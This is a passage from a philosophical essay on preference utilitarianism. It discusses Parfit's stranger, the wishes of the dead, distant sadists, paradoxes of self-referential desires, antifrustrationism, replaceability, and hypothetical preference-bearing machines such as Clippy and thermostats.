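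This reply saves much of the theory. Every informed Irene in the examples would give some away and keep some, so a trustee who gave away everything would be making a mistake by her standards. Where a person's informed selves disagree, a preference utilitarian could say that neither option is better for her. That is a modest version of what Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls moral indefinability. But the theory also has to add Irene's preferences to other people's. As with the two valuations of a mug, a range such as $25,000 to $75,000 will often be too imprecise for us to determine whether her interests outweigh someone else's.

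Researchers could partly test whether people's values converge by giving randomly chosen groups the same facts and arguments in different orders and formats, then checking whether the groups' views grew closer as they learned more. The results would have to last, since agreement on the day might only reflect the groups' mood.

The limited evidence available gives some reason for doubt. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman presented moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers and to other people with a similar level of education. The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. The effect was no smaller when participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to think about other versions of the case. These were brief online tests, far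 from a lifetime of reflection with all the facts, but they count against the idea that a little more expertise and care will make order irrelevant.

Agreement would not always be good evidence either. Suppose becoming fully informed always required reading the egoist novel, and every reader became an egoist. All of Irene's informed selves would agree, but she could still wonder whether they agreed only because of the novel's influence. Their agreement would be more convincing if versions of her who had never read the novel agreed too.

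## Desires about things a person will never know about

Irene wants to help strangers, most of whom she will never meet. When a stranger on another continent gets her money and recovers from an illness, preference utilitarians usually assume that Irene's own life goes better. But many preferences seem to have little to do with the person's own good, so even if we knew exactly what a fully informed Irene would want, we could still ask whether the stranger's recovery benefits her.

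The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best* (1984), imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again. Later the stranger is cured, but Parfit never hears of it. If a person's life goes better whenever he gets what he wants, the cure made Parfit's life better, which he finds implausible. (The case is known as the stranger on the train because, as Heathwood explains in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, the two first meet on a train earlier in Parfit's book.)

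The problem arises because a preference counts as satisfied when the thing preferred is actually the case, much as a number satisfies an equation. The person need not feel satisfied or even find out, as Heathwood (2014) notes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*. Harsanyi's objection to hedonism depends on this meaning, but it also lets satisfaction depend on facts anywhere in the universe. Shelly Kagan imagines someone who hopes that the number of atoms in the universe is prime. Carlsmith imagines a man who prays and weeps for an even number of tennis balls in a distant box he will never see. Carlsmith would gladly add a ball for him, but is less sure how much he would pay to do it.

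More information would not remove such preferences. *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* (Barrett, 2025) points out that many of them are informed and sensible. Parfit, for example, could know everything about the stranger and still want him to live.

Whether such desires count also affects other people, because a preference utilitarian adds everyone's preferences together. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients, each of whom wants it with strength 10. One of them is Parfit's stranger, and Parfit's wish for his recovery has strength 1. If that wish counts, the stranger gets the drug by 11 to 10, so it determines which patient lives even though Parfit will never know the outcome.

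### The wishes of the dead

If a preference can count when the person never learns the outcome, it is hard to see why death should make a difference. Parfit describes an exile who tried hard to be a good parent and can no longer get news of his children. Partly because of his mistakes, one of them is unemployable, another has a breakdown and a third becomes a petty thief. Being a successful parent was one of the things he wanted most, so Parfit thinks anyone who counts preferences about a person's own life should say his life has gone worse. If the children's lives instead go wrong only after he dies, his death merely guarantees that he will never find out, which we have already treated as irrelevant.

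Most people respect some wishes of the dead, such as those about burial, though Heathwood notes that we may do so for reasons other than the dead person's benefit. Other wishes stop mattering once the person no longer has them. Someone may want for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but hate the idea when the day comes, and forcing him to jump would not benefit him. A wish about one's burial is different, because the person wants it carried out even though he will no longer be there to want it. Dale Dorsey has suggested that fulfilling a past wish benefits the person at the time when he had it.

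The wishes of the dead could have a large effect on the sum, since the dead outnumber the living by more than ten to one. If most of them wanted their descendants to keep their religion, their wishes might outweigh those of the living about how the living should worship. Harsanyi's rule that only present preferences count would seem to exclude the dead, who have none. But suppose a dying woman who will never see her garden again wants it left as it is. Under this rule, we have to count her wish if we decide an hour before her death, but we can ignore it if we decide an hour after.

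### Attempts to limit which preferences count

In 1980 Mark Overvold proposed a self-regarding limit, under which a preference bears on my welfare only if it is for something that requires me to exist at the time it is the case. This excludes the stranger's cure, the number of atoms and everything that happens after I die. It also excludes a fan's wish for her team to win, since the team could win without her, though Heathwood points out that some fans care about this as much as about anything in their own lives. The limit is also too loose in one respect. I have to exist to do my duty, so if I ruin myself doing it because that is what I want most, then under Overvold's test, satisfying that wish benefits me.

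Parfit's own suggestion, the success theory, counts only preferences about one's own life. On this theory, an exile who simply wants his children to thrive does not have a worse life if an avalanche kills one of them without his knowledge, but an exile who wanted to be a successful parent does if his own mistakes ruin their lives. Parfit admits that it may be unclear what this limit excludes, since the first exile could say that he wants to live the life of someone whose children thrive, which sounds like a preference about his own life. Parfit replies that when he cuts his cheek shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has really happened to Confucius. This reply addresses the exile's case, but the success theory still does not count the fan's preference.

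Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, counts a satisfied preference as a benefit only if the person is aware that it has been satisfied, whatever the preference is about. A fan benefits when she sees her team win, and in Parfit's example, someone who wants a stranger to recover from an illness would benefit if he were told of the recovery. But the awareness requirement also implies that your spouse's affair does you no harm if you never discover it.

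Heathwood prefers a stronger version, on which a person is well off to the extent that she believes she is getting what she wants, whether or not the belief is true. We could then benefit Parfit as much by falsely telling him that the stranger was cured as by curing the stranger. Heathwood accepts that this is a form of hedonism and argues that the best versions of hedonism and the desire theory are the same. A preference utilitarian who agrees with him gives up Harsanyi's reason for rejecting hedonism, because a person with false friends would be as well off as a person with real ones.

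Barrett thinks that requiring awareness does not solve even the original case. If Parfit hears of the cure and is still glad of it, the benefit still seems to belong to the stranger. Barrett would count only what a person wants for his or her own sake. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his, and Barrett treats this difference as a basic feature of wanting, like strength. This view gives sensible answers in most of the cases above, but it is difficult to apply because the father will cheer just as loudly either way and may not know which kind of wish he has.

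Some philosophers accept that the cure improves Parfit's life after all. Heathwood's guide describes the problem as having no received solution.

### Helping people on their own terms

These limits all concern what is good for a person, but a preference utilitarian also needs to know how to help people. Carlsmith argues that a helper who adopts one of these limits will end up imposing his own will on the people he helps.

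In the main example, Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob mostly wants pleasure for Sally too. A helper can give five units of pleasure to each of them or nine units to Sally alone. If he counts only the pleasure each person gets, he will choose the equal split because it totals ten units rather than nine. Only the helper prefers this choice, and Sally and Bob are both angry when they find out and would remain so after any amount of reflection.

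Carlsmith is addressing people who think there are no objective facts about welfare, so they can't say that the helper knew what was really good for Bob. He compares the helper to a grandmother who gives a boy a guide to wildflowers when he asked for an Xbox. The boy may like the book better than nothing, but she chose it by her own taste, which Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy was supposed to prevent.

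The legal scholar Howard Chang (2000) argues in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that a theory can exclude objectionable preferences when people disagree and still follow everyone's wishes when they agree. In Carlsmith's case, Sally would get the nine units, because neither she nor Bob objects. The exclusions then matter only when someone would lose because of what other people want for her. Chang concedes that social rankings of this kind violate some conditions that social choice theorists often impose. The solution is also only partial, because if a third person would lose even slightly by the arrangement, we again have to decide whether Bob's wish for Sally counts.

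### The distant sadists

Carlsmith still rejects the unlimited theory, because he is not willing to satisfy every preference. He imagines a great many sadists scattered across the universe who all want suffering to occur in one patch of desert they will never see.

Suppose that one woman would suffer there, that her preference against it has strength 1,000,000, and that each of n sadists wants it with strength 1. If nobody else cares, making her suffer changes the total by

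n × 1 − 1,000,000.

Once there are 1,000,001 sadists who want a woman to suffer, her suffering produces a net gain in preference satisfaction, even though none of them will learn of it or get any pleasure from it. A hedonistic utilitarian would count no benefit to offset her pain, so in this case preference utilitarianism gives a worse answer than the theory it was meant to improve on.

A defender can point out that kind people have preferences too. If m people want nobody to suffer in the desert, each with strength 1, the sadists win only if n is greater than 1,000,000 + m. In the real world there are surely far more kind people than sadists. But the woman's safety then depends on how many people sympathise with her and how many are sadists.

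Hare gave a similar defence. He granted that if the Nazis' desire to be rid of the Jews had been strong enough to outweigh all the suffering that satisfying it caused, utilitarians ought to satisfy it. But he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had a desire that strong, and that our ordinary moral principles are not designed for fantastic cases. Chang replies that the desire need not be fantastically strong. If there are enough persecutors for each victim, their combined desires outweigh the victims' suffering, however mild each desire is and however much each victim suffers.

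Carlsmith also compares the sadists with people who want to cover the same desert in buildings (paperclips, in his own example) against the strong wishes of one conservationist. The numbers could be identical in both cases, yet many of us would let the majority have its way in the second. If we treat the two cases differently, we must be relying on something other than the strength of the preferences. Sen makes the same point with a society of two people. In one outcome, the government takes money from the richer person and gives it to the poorer one. In another, it lets the poorer one torture the richer one. If each person's utility is the same in both outcomes, a utilitarian has to rank the outcomes equally.

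Any of the limits in the previous section, except in the success theory's vaguer borderline cases, would exclude the preferences of Carlsmith's sadists, who will never know what happens and whose own lives it does not affect. The limits would not exclude all malicious preferences. Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that they find it very disagreeable merely to know that a small minority lives among them. These people know about the minority, and they want relief for themselves from their own discomfort.

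### Excluding malicious and external preferences

In his chapter of the collection edited by Sen and Williams, Harsanyi excludes preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the utilitarian sum, even when a fully informed person would still have them. He still counts a sadist as a member of the moral community, but not the hostile part of the sadist's personality. He argues that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige me to help him hurt another out of spite.

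This is a humane rule, but it does not follow from preference autonomy, which does not concern motives. Harsanyi could answer that preference autonomy determines only what is good for the sadist, and that we can refuse to help him without denying that he would benefit. But then the right act no longer depends on everyone's total welfare, as utilitarians say it does. Malicious preferences are also hard to identify. A worker who wants the boss to cancel a colleague's bonus may be envious or may think the bonus unfair. Harsanyi mentions the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who held that we only have to respect legitimate interests. He regrets that Nelson offered no clear test of legitimacy, but does not provide one himself.

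The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a different distinction in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), between personal preferences, about what I get, and external preferences, about what other people get. To adapt his example, suppose a town can build either a swimming pool or a theatre. Forty people want to swim and fifty want to see plays. Another twenty would use neither but want the swimmers to have their pool because they admire athletes. If all the preferences are equally strong, the pool wins by 60 to 50, although more people would use the theatre. Dworkin called this a form of double counting, because the swimmers benefit from their admirers' preferences as well as their own.

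H. L. A. Hart objected that nobody's preference counts twice. Each of the 110 residents counts once, and leaving out the twenty admirers means not counting them at all. Hart is right if the sum is meant to measure preferences, but Dworkin has a point if it is meant to measure how much people benefit, since only forty of the residents will swim. His exclusion also has some basis in the theory, because impartiality is part of its appeal, and a patient's claim to a drug should not depend on whether a philosopher he met on a train liked him.

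However, Dworkin's rule excludes kind desires along with cruel ones. It would discount a mother's wish for her son to recover and Irene's wish to help strangers. It would also fail to exclude some prejudiced desires, since Williams's majority could say that they only want pleasant surroundings for themselves.

Dworkin's remedy was to give people rights, which forbid some outcomes however many people want them. The political theorist Robert Goodin thinks rights act too late. A right against torture prevents the torture the sadists want, but their malice can still affect the choice among the remaining options, such as which prisoners to put in the coldest cells. Goodin would remove the malicious preferences before adding up the rest, which he calls laundering preferences. To avoid appealing to outside values, he looks for reasons within a person's own preferences to disregard some of them.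 Jack the smoker's wish to quit, for instance, is a reason to discount his urge to smoke. Goodin also argues that people partly launder their own preferences when they make decisions together.

Where laundering works, it follows from the theory, because it relies on what the person himself wants. A man who is ashamed of his cruelty gives us a reason to ignore it, but a sadist who has thought about his sadism and is content with it does not, and the sadists in Carlsmith's example could all be like this. To exclude them, we have to bring in the judgement that suffering matters more than their wish for it. Carlsmith accepts this. He would do a lot to help people on their own terms, but he admits that even his altruism imposes his own values to some extent.

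### Preferences about satisfying preferences

Some preferences cause a different kind of trouble because they are about how well preferences are satisfied. In *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, Bradley (2007) imagines Epimenides, a man with only two desires. He wants an apple, with strength 5, and does not get one. He also wants his life to go badly, with strength 10. Suppose each satisfied desire adds its strength to his welfare and each frustrated desire subtracts it.

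- If his wish for a bad life is satisfied, his welfare is −5 + 10 = 5. His life then goes well, so the wish is not satisfied.
- If the wish is not satisfied, his welfare is −5 − 10 = −15. His life then goes badly, so the wish is satisfied.

The contradiction appears only when the rest of his life is close to the line between good and bad. If he had wanted the apple with strength 50, his life would have gone badly either way.

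Bradley describes Jeff, who has done terrible things and has a strong sense of justice. After reflection, Jeff might well want his life to go badly, so full information might not remove such wishes, contrary to what a defender might expect. We could exclude them by refusing to count any preference about preferences, but that would also exclude a smoker's wish to stop craving cigarettes, which surely matters to how well her life goes.

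Excluding preferences about a whole life is not enough either. Bradley imagines someone who lives for two days. On Tuesday, all he wants is for Wednesday not to go well. On Wednesday, all he wants is for Tuesday to have gone well. Suppose his Tuesday wish is satisfied. Then Tuesday goes well, which satisfies his Wednesday wish, so Wednesday goes well too and his Tuesday wish is not satisfied. If instead his Tuesday wish is not satisfied, Tuesday does not go well, so Wednesday does not go well either, and his Tuesday wish is satisfied.

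Skow (2009) proposes in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire* that preferences can be partly satisfied. Suppose Epimenides's wish for a bad life is fully satisfied when his welfare is −10, fully frustrated when it is 10, and satisfied or frustrated in proportion in between. If the rest of his life contributes −5 and the wish is a quarter satisfied, adding 2.5, his welfare is −2.5. That is the level at which the wish is a quarter satisfied, so the figures are consistent, and his life goes somewhat badly. This seems a reasonable repair, because people can be more or less badly off. It is less clear that it helps with a case from *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism* (Davies 2023), in which Pythagoras wants fewer than ten of his desires to be satisfied and exactly nine of his others are. If this desire is satisfied, the total is ten, so it is not satisfied; if it is not satisfied, the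 total is nine, so it is.

Two people can create a loop even if neither has a preference about his own welfare. In Skow's example, A wants only that B be well off, while B wants only that A be badly off. If A is well off, B does not get what he wants and is badly off, so A does not get what he wants and is badly off too.

Even mutual affection can make the sums fail. Suppose that two altruists each have a utility made up of how far their other preferences are satisfied, s, plus a fraction a of the other person's utility:

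u₁ = s₁ + a·u₂

u₂ = s₂ + a·u₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives u₁ = s₁ + a·s₂ + a²·u₁. As long as a is below 1, we can solve this:

u₁ = (s₁ + a·s₂) / (1 − a²), and in the same way u₂ = (s₂ + a·s₁) / (1 − a²).

The table shows the results when s₁ is 6 and s₂ is 3.

| a | u₁ | u₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 450.8 | 449.2 | 900 |

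The total is (s₁ + s₂) / (1 − a). It grows because each person's gain is also a gain for the other, which is again a gain for the first, and so on. When a is 1, the equations become u₁ = 6 + u₂ and u₂ = 3 + u₁, which together imply the impossible result u₁ = u₁ + 9. The equations have a solution at a = 1 only if s₁ and s₂ sum to zero, and then they have infinitely many. When a is 2, the solution makes no sense as a measure of welfare, because u₁ is −4, u₂ is −5, and giving either person more of what they otherwise want would lower both figures.

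In larger groups, much weaker affection is enough to cause a contradiction. If 101 people each give every other person's utility a weight of a, their total utility is the sum of their s values divided by 1 − 100a. The equations break down at a = 1/100, when each person gives each of the others a hundredth of the weight they give themselves.

Even when the equations have a solution, a preference utilitarian may not like it. If a is 0.5, giving either altruist one more unit of s adds 2 to the total, while giving it to someone with no such ties adds 1. She would have to favour people who love each other over people who are alone, which is close to what Dworkin objected to.

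If we followed Dworkin and added up only s₁ and s₂, we would ignore what the altruists want for each other, just as the helper ignored Bob. A better fix is to let each of them care about the other's s instead of the other's whole utility. The first altruist's utility is then s₁ + a·s₂, which creates no loop, even when a is 1. But this misdescribes some people, such as a husband who wants his wife to have whatever she wants, including what she wants for him.

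Carlsmith mentions an extreme case, a city of saints who each want only whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences overall. Any ranking of outcomes would then fit, because if the saints all adopted it, it would also best satisfy their preferences. The same would be true of people who wanted only to follow preference utilitarianism, so the theory can guide them only if at least some of them also want something else.

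## Creating desires in order to satisfy them

If satisfying preferences is what matters, we can do good by giving people new preferences that are easy to satisfy. Parfit used an imaginary drug to cast doubt on this. In his example, he injects you with the drug, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, though it would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour. Parfit has given you a lifetime's supply, so you never have to wait that long. The injections bring no pleasure and have no other effects.

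If you live for another fifty years, you will have 50 × 365 = 18,250 strong desires that you would otherwise have lacked, and you will satisfy every one. You may also wish every day that you were not an addict. But if each craving has strength 10 and each day's wish to be free of the drug has strength 4, then adding up satisfied desires and subtracting frustrated ones gives

18,250 × (10 − 4) = 109,500.

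Suppose Parfit gets you addicted to a drug that gives no pleasure, then supplies it whenever you want it. Anyone who measures a life by adding up its satisfied desires has to say that he did you a great favour, which Parfit found implausible. We can't avoid this conclusion by ignoring every desire that a person would rather not have, because someone in severe pain would rather not have such a strong desire for relief, and that desire surely counts.

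Parfit's answer was to count only global preferences, which are about a person's life as a whole or a large part of it. A craving at seven in the morning is a local preference, so on this theory the 18,250 cravings have no weight of their own. Your preference for living without the drug counts because it is global. Parfit made a similar point by comparing fifty wonderful years with an endless life that was barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If we add up local preferences, the endless life eventually has the higher total, but you may well prefer the fifty years.

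Global preferences give the right answer here because the drug doesn't change them. Suppose a chemist alters the drug so that it also makes you delighted to be an addict. Before the injection you prefer a life without the drug, and afterwards you prefer a life with it, perhaps more strongly than you have ever preferred anything. Your global preferences now conflict in the way Nora's did when she was deciding whether to have a child.

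You might object that you also want nobody to tamper with your preferences. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke explains that we could remove that wish first and then change the preferences it protected, when you no longer have any wish against the change. The exception is a wish that nobody interfere with that wish itself, which we can't remove without frustrating it, but this is one frustrated wish to weigh against everything the drug adds.

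### Real addicts

Harsanyi thought drug addiction was a good test of his theory. An ordinary addict knows that the drug reduces his control over his life and may ruin his health, his work and his family. He also knows that he enjoys it and that withdrawal would be very unpleasant. Harsanyi relies on the addict's considered judgement, as he does with Jack the smoker. If the addict decides after careful reflection that he would be better off continuing, we have to accept that. A dying patient who depends on painkillers will usually have much less reason to stop.

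Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy may give a different result, because a craving that survives it counts as rational. Harsanyi asks why an addict who thinks he would be better off cured should accept this result over his own judgment when he could still try medication, hypnosis or behaviour therapy.

Harsanyi can easily deal with Parfit's original drug, because on reflection you don't want the injection, and once addicted you would want a cure. The improved drug is harder for him, because after the injection you judge on reflection that you are better off as an addict. He could dismiss this preference as spurious, like the hand-washer's compulsion, but unlike the hand-washer, you feel no inner pressure that you would like to be rid of. Since he counts only present preferences, he has to say that the injection is bad for you until you have had it and good for you from then on.

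### Kate and the red tree

Examples involving addiction may bias our judgement, since they make us think of people whose lives have gone badly wrong. *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (Dietz, 2023) discusses an example from the philosopher Christoph Fehige that avoids this problem. In it, we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. Her wish harms nobody, and it has already come true. Fehige doubts that we have done her a favour.

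Dietz suggests that the pill seems pointless because the world is supposed to fit our desires, whereas our beliefs are supposed to fit the world. Making Kate want what is already the case therefore looks like cheating, much as it would be cheating to make our beliefs more accurate by changing the world to match them.

We could use the same trick with every fact. Zinke imagines a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her the strongest possible preference for whatever is actually the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she very much wants it to be even. Fehige and Wessels (1998), in *Preferences*, ask whether someone who wanted as much satisfaction as possible would have to welcome such brainwashing, which would make her want the world's murders along with everything else that happens.

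Still, giving people new desires is sometimes kind. Dietz mentions Heathwood's point that we can benefit a friend by introducing her to a hobby or a dish she will come to love. Zinke describes Ann, a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice. Singing lessons won't help, so her parents should try to interest her in painting or sport. But neither example shows that a new satisfied desire is good in itself. The friend presumably already wanted to enjoy herself, and Ann is better off partly because she has lost a wish that was never going to come true. Kate's pill is a better test because it gives her no enjoyment and removes no hopeless wish.

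### What a satisfied desire is worth

Suppose for simplicity that all desires are equally strong. Let s be the value of creating a desire and satisfying it, compared with not creating it, and let −f be the value of creating a desire that then goes unsatisfied. A life with m satisfied desires and k frustrated ones has the value

V = m·s − k·f.

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues that a satisfied preference and no preference are equally good, other things being equal. He calls this view antifrustrationism, and it implies that s is 0. Satisfying a wish Kate already has is still worth f, because it raises the wish's contribution from −f to 0. In a passage quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*, Fehige writes that what matters about preferences is that "they don't have a frustrated existence".

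One cannot consistently be neutral about creating both satisfied and frustrated desires. If having a satisfied desire is exactly as good as having no desire, and better than having a frustrated one, then by transitivity having no desire is also better than having a frustrated one. So anyone who agrees with Fehige about Kate has to accept that creating a frustrated desire makes things worse.

The table shows the value of several lives when f is 1.

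| | s = 1 | s = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No life | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 satisfied desires | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 satisfied desires and one frustrated | 999 | −1 |
| The same life with Parfit's 18,250 cravings added | 19,249 | −1 |

If s, the value of a satisfied desire, is above zero, there is no limit to how many desires we should create. An advertiser who makes millions of people want a gadget and then sells it to them has done them good, even if they get no pleasure from it. Enough new satisfied desires would outweigh a frustrated one even if f, the badness of a frustrated desire, were much larger than s. If f is 1,000 times s, it takes 1,001 satisfied wishes about trees to outweigh one frustrated wish. Idealising preferences does not solve the problem because, as Dietz points out, we have no reason to think that a new desire would disappear once the person was fully informed.

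The same formula favours creating any person whose satisfied desires outweigh her frustrated ones. Ten billion people with a V of 1,000 each have a total of ten trillion. Eleven trillion people with a V of 1 each have a higher total, although each has a life barely better than nothing. Parfit called this kind of conclusion repugnant. The easiest way to raise the total might be to create vast numbers of minds whose only desire is that two plus two equal four, since that desire is always satisfied.

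If s is 0, V can never be above zero. A life in which every wish came true would be no better than no life, and a single frustrated wish would make it worse. Carlsmith points out that an empty universe would then be better than a utopia in which someone gets a paper cut. According to Dietz, Fehige accepts these conclusions, and so does David Benatar, a philosopher known for arguing that it is better never to have been born.

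Antifrustrationism also makes it hard to explain why death is bad for people who have few wishes about the future. Dietz's examples are a newborn baby, a carefree teenager and someone with a broken heart. If they died painlessly, they would lose only the satisfaction of desires they don't yet have, which is worth nothing when s is 0. Most people want to go on living, and killing them would frustrate that desire. But an antifrustrationist has to weigh that frustration against all the frustrations that the rest of their lives would bring.

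### Singer's ledger and replacing people

Singer discussed created preferences in later editions of *Practical Ethics*, partly because of an objection from Hart. A preference utilitarian allows other people's preferences to outweigh someone's wish to live. Hart asked why new preferences, created to replace that person's, could not outweigh it too.

Suppose Maria has 100 desires and will satisfy 80 of them if she lives. Killing her now would frustrate all 100. We could then create someone with 200 desires that are all easy to satisfy.

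| | s = 1, f = 1 | s = 0, f = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maria lives | 80 − 20 = 60 | −20 |
| We replace Maria | 200 − 100 = 100 | −100 |

Singer suggested that we think of creating an unsatisfied preference as entering a debit in a moral ledger. Satisfying the preference only cancels the debit, so the new person's 200 satisfied desires earn no credit to offset the harm to Maria, as the right-hand column shows. We can therefore explain why we may not replace her and still hold that only preferences matter.

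But Singer saw that the ledger also counts against having children. Even a very happy child will have some wishes that never come true, so her account will end below zero. Only other people's preferences, such as her parents' wish for a family, could justify having her. Singer also compared life to a long and uncertain journey, in which people invest hope and effort. Stopping a traveller halfway thwarts her plans, whereas someone who never sets out has no plans to thwart. The comparison explains why killing Maria is worse than never creating her, but it gives no reason to think a world of happy people is better than an empty one.

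Replacement can also happen within a single life. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined that he was married, devoted to his friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and that someone offered him a pill that would exchange these attachments for new desires. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* (St. Jules, 2024) discusses a version in which the pill would make him want only to read about science. The pill is assumed to leave him better satisfied by every measure, including his global preferences, which concern his life as a whole, so appealing to those preferences doesn't help him justify refusing it. Rawls objected that utilitarians who reason this way treat us as "bare persons", ready to abandon any attachment or loyalty for greater overall satisfaction.

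A preference utilitarian can reply that in practice we should never force such a pill on anyone, because we might be wrong about its effects and people would stop trusting one another. St. Jules accepts this but thinks the pill would be worse for Arneson even if it worked as promised. One could also say that his old and new satisfactions are too different to compare, but then we would have no reason to stop a friend from swallowing the pill by accident. Arneson himself wrote that if this happened to a friend, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for them.

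A compromise is to give created desires some weight, but less than existing ones. If they have half the weight, the 200 new desires only make up for the 100 frustrated ones, so replacing Maria scores 0 while letting her live still scores 60. But replacing her with someone who has 400 easily satisfied desires would score 100, so the compromise makes replacing Maria harder to justify but doesn't rule it out.

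Zinke considers a rule that we should satisfy the preferences people already have, and change them only when we can't satisfy them. The rule gives sensible answers about Ann and Arneson. But Zinke suspects that the only reason to adopt it is respect for autonomy, which is out of place in a theory where only satisfied preferences have value. Harsanyi could appeal to preference autonomy, but that principle does not settle which of a person's wants to use when we can decide what she will want.

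### People who never exist

The calculations so far give someone who never exists a score of zero. This is natural for a hedonist, since nobody can feel pleasure without existing. But a preference can be satisfied without the person's knowledge, and perhaps after her death, so it is not obvious that she must exist at all for it to be satisfied.

Carlsmith raises this puzzle with Clippy, a robot that wants as many paperclips as possible. Suppose we have enough metal for 1,000 paperclips. If we build Clippy, its body will use most of the metal, and it will make 400 paperclips from the rest. If Clippy's preferences count whether or not we build it, we should make the 1,000 paperclips ourselves, because Clippy would want that. If they count only in worlds where Clippy exists, building it produces 400 paperclips' worth of satisfaction and not building it produces none. As long as s is above zero,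 we should then build Clippy for its own sake, even though it would have preferred us not to.

If we therefore count the preferences of agents who never exist, we have to count those of infinitely many possible agents, not just Clippy's. One of them wants as few paperclips as possible, and for every ranking of worlds, some possible agent holds the exact opposite. These preferences might cancel out, so that nothing we do makes any difference, or their sum might have no definite value. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith lists possible people among the problems that he thinks make pure preference utilitarianism fail.

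### Counting only preferences that exist anyway

We could avoid most of these problems by ignoring any preference that our own choice would create. The political philosopher Brian Barry suggested in 1989 that someone who values satisfied desires might favour "making desires satisfied" but be neutral about "making satisfied desires". Dietz examines several ways of turning this slogan into a theory and finds serious drawbacks in all of them.

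The simplest solution is to count only the desires people have now, but this ignores the good of preparing for desires they will have later. Suppose a hypnotist is going to make a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval French poem. A bystander can't prevent this, but he can order the book today so that it arrives in time. He surely does her some good by ordering it, even though she doesn't want it yet.

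To allow for this, we could count every desire that will exist whatever we do. The bystander then counts the woman's future wish because he can't control whether she will have it, while the hypnotist ignores it because he can. But this makes the woman's welfare depend on who is assessing it. It also has an odd result if she can't prevent the hypnosis either. The new wish will then exist whatever she does, so she should regard having it and getting the book as a benefit, even though the hypnotist, who causes all this, should not.

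Ignoring preferences that depend on our choice is a more serious problem when our options lead to different people. If Deborah, in Pettigrew's example, waits until her virus has gone, she will have a different child from the one she would conceive now. Each child's existence depends on her choice, so we would have to ignore everything that either child would want. Deborah happens to prefer waiting. On this view, if neither she nor anyone else minded, she would have no reason to wait, or even to avoid having a child whose every wish would be frustrated.

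Large policies have the same effect, because they influence who meets whom and when they have children. Two centuries after a country chooses its energy policy, its population may include nobody who would have existed under a different policy. A government that counted only preferences that would exist whatever it chose would then ignore everyone alive by then. We could change the rule so that possible people's frustrated preferences count against creating them, while their satisfied ones don't count in favour. But that is Fehige's view again, and it would rule out having nearly any child.

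We could also compare options two at a time and count only the people who exist in both. Suppose a couple can have no child, have a daughter whose life has a value of 5, or have the same daughter and give her a better start, so that her life has a value of 10. If nobody else is affected, having no child is exactly as good as either of the other options, because the daughter exists in only one of the two outcomes. But giving her the better start is better than not doing so, because she exists in both. This ranking is not transitive, so it violates one of the conditions that Harsanyi's aggregation theorem places on society's preferences. The theorem also applies only to a fixed population, so the couple can't use it to decide which of the three judgements to give up.

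## Minds with alien or far stronger preferences

Suppose a great many robots like Clippy already exist in distant star systems. Each wants the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible, and none will ever meet us or find out what we do. We can spend our money on saving human lives or on factories that turn steel into paperclips. Carlsmith points out that if there are enough of these robots, a preference utilitarian has to build the factories.

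Carlsmith would refuse. But unlike the distant sadists, the robots don't want to harm anyone, so we can't dismiss their preferences as malicious. We could count only preferences about a being's own life, but the problem would return if the robots wanted to own the paperclips and we could deliver them.

Preference utilitarianism favors the robots over us only if they have preferences and we can compare the strength of those preferences with ours. We seldom doubt that other people have preferences, and we can usually guess roughly how strong they are. We can't assume either of these things about a paperclip-making robot.

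### Which things have preferences

Carlsmith's sympathy for Clippy depends on how he describes it. If Clippy lies awake in its robot bed, hoping for more paperclips, Carlsmith would happily make it a few. If Clippy is just a mobile factory running clever software, with no consciousness or emotion, he loses interest. He finds this difference hard to justify, because both versions pursue paperclips equally well, and preference utilitarianism is supposed to count preferences rather than feelings.

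Philosophers disagree about whether wanting something requires consciousness. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) surveys the main theories. On the most popular theory, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. An unconscious factory could easily meet this condition. On the hedonic theory, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so a being that can't feel pleasure wants nothing.

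If goal-directed behaviour is enough for having preferences, many things have them. Brian Tomasik, in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, asks whether a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees wants the room to be at that temperature, and whether we frustrate it by opening a window. He is willing to give the thermostat an extremely small moral weight, and would rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for thirty seconds. But simple physical processes that behave a little like thermostats are so common that they might still make up most of the total moral weight. Tomasik replies that a digital thermostat is far more complex than a bond between two atoms, and that complexity may add moral weight. That seems reasonable, but a preference utilitarian would then be counting complexity as well as preferences.

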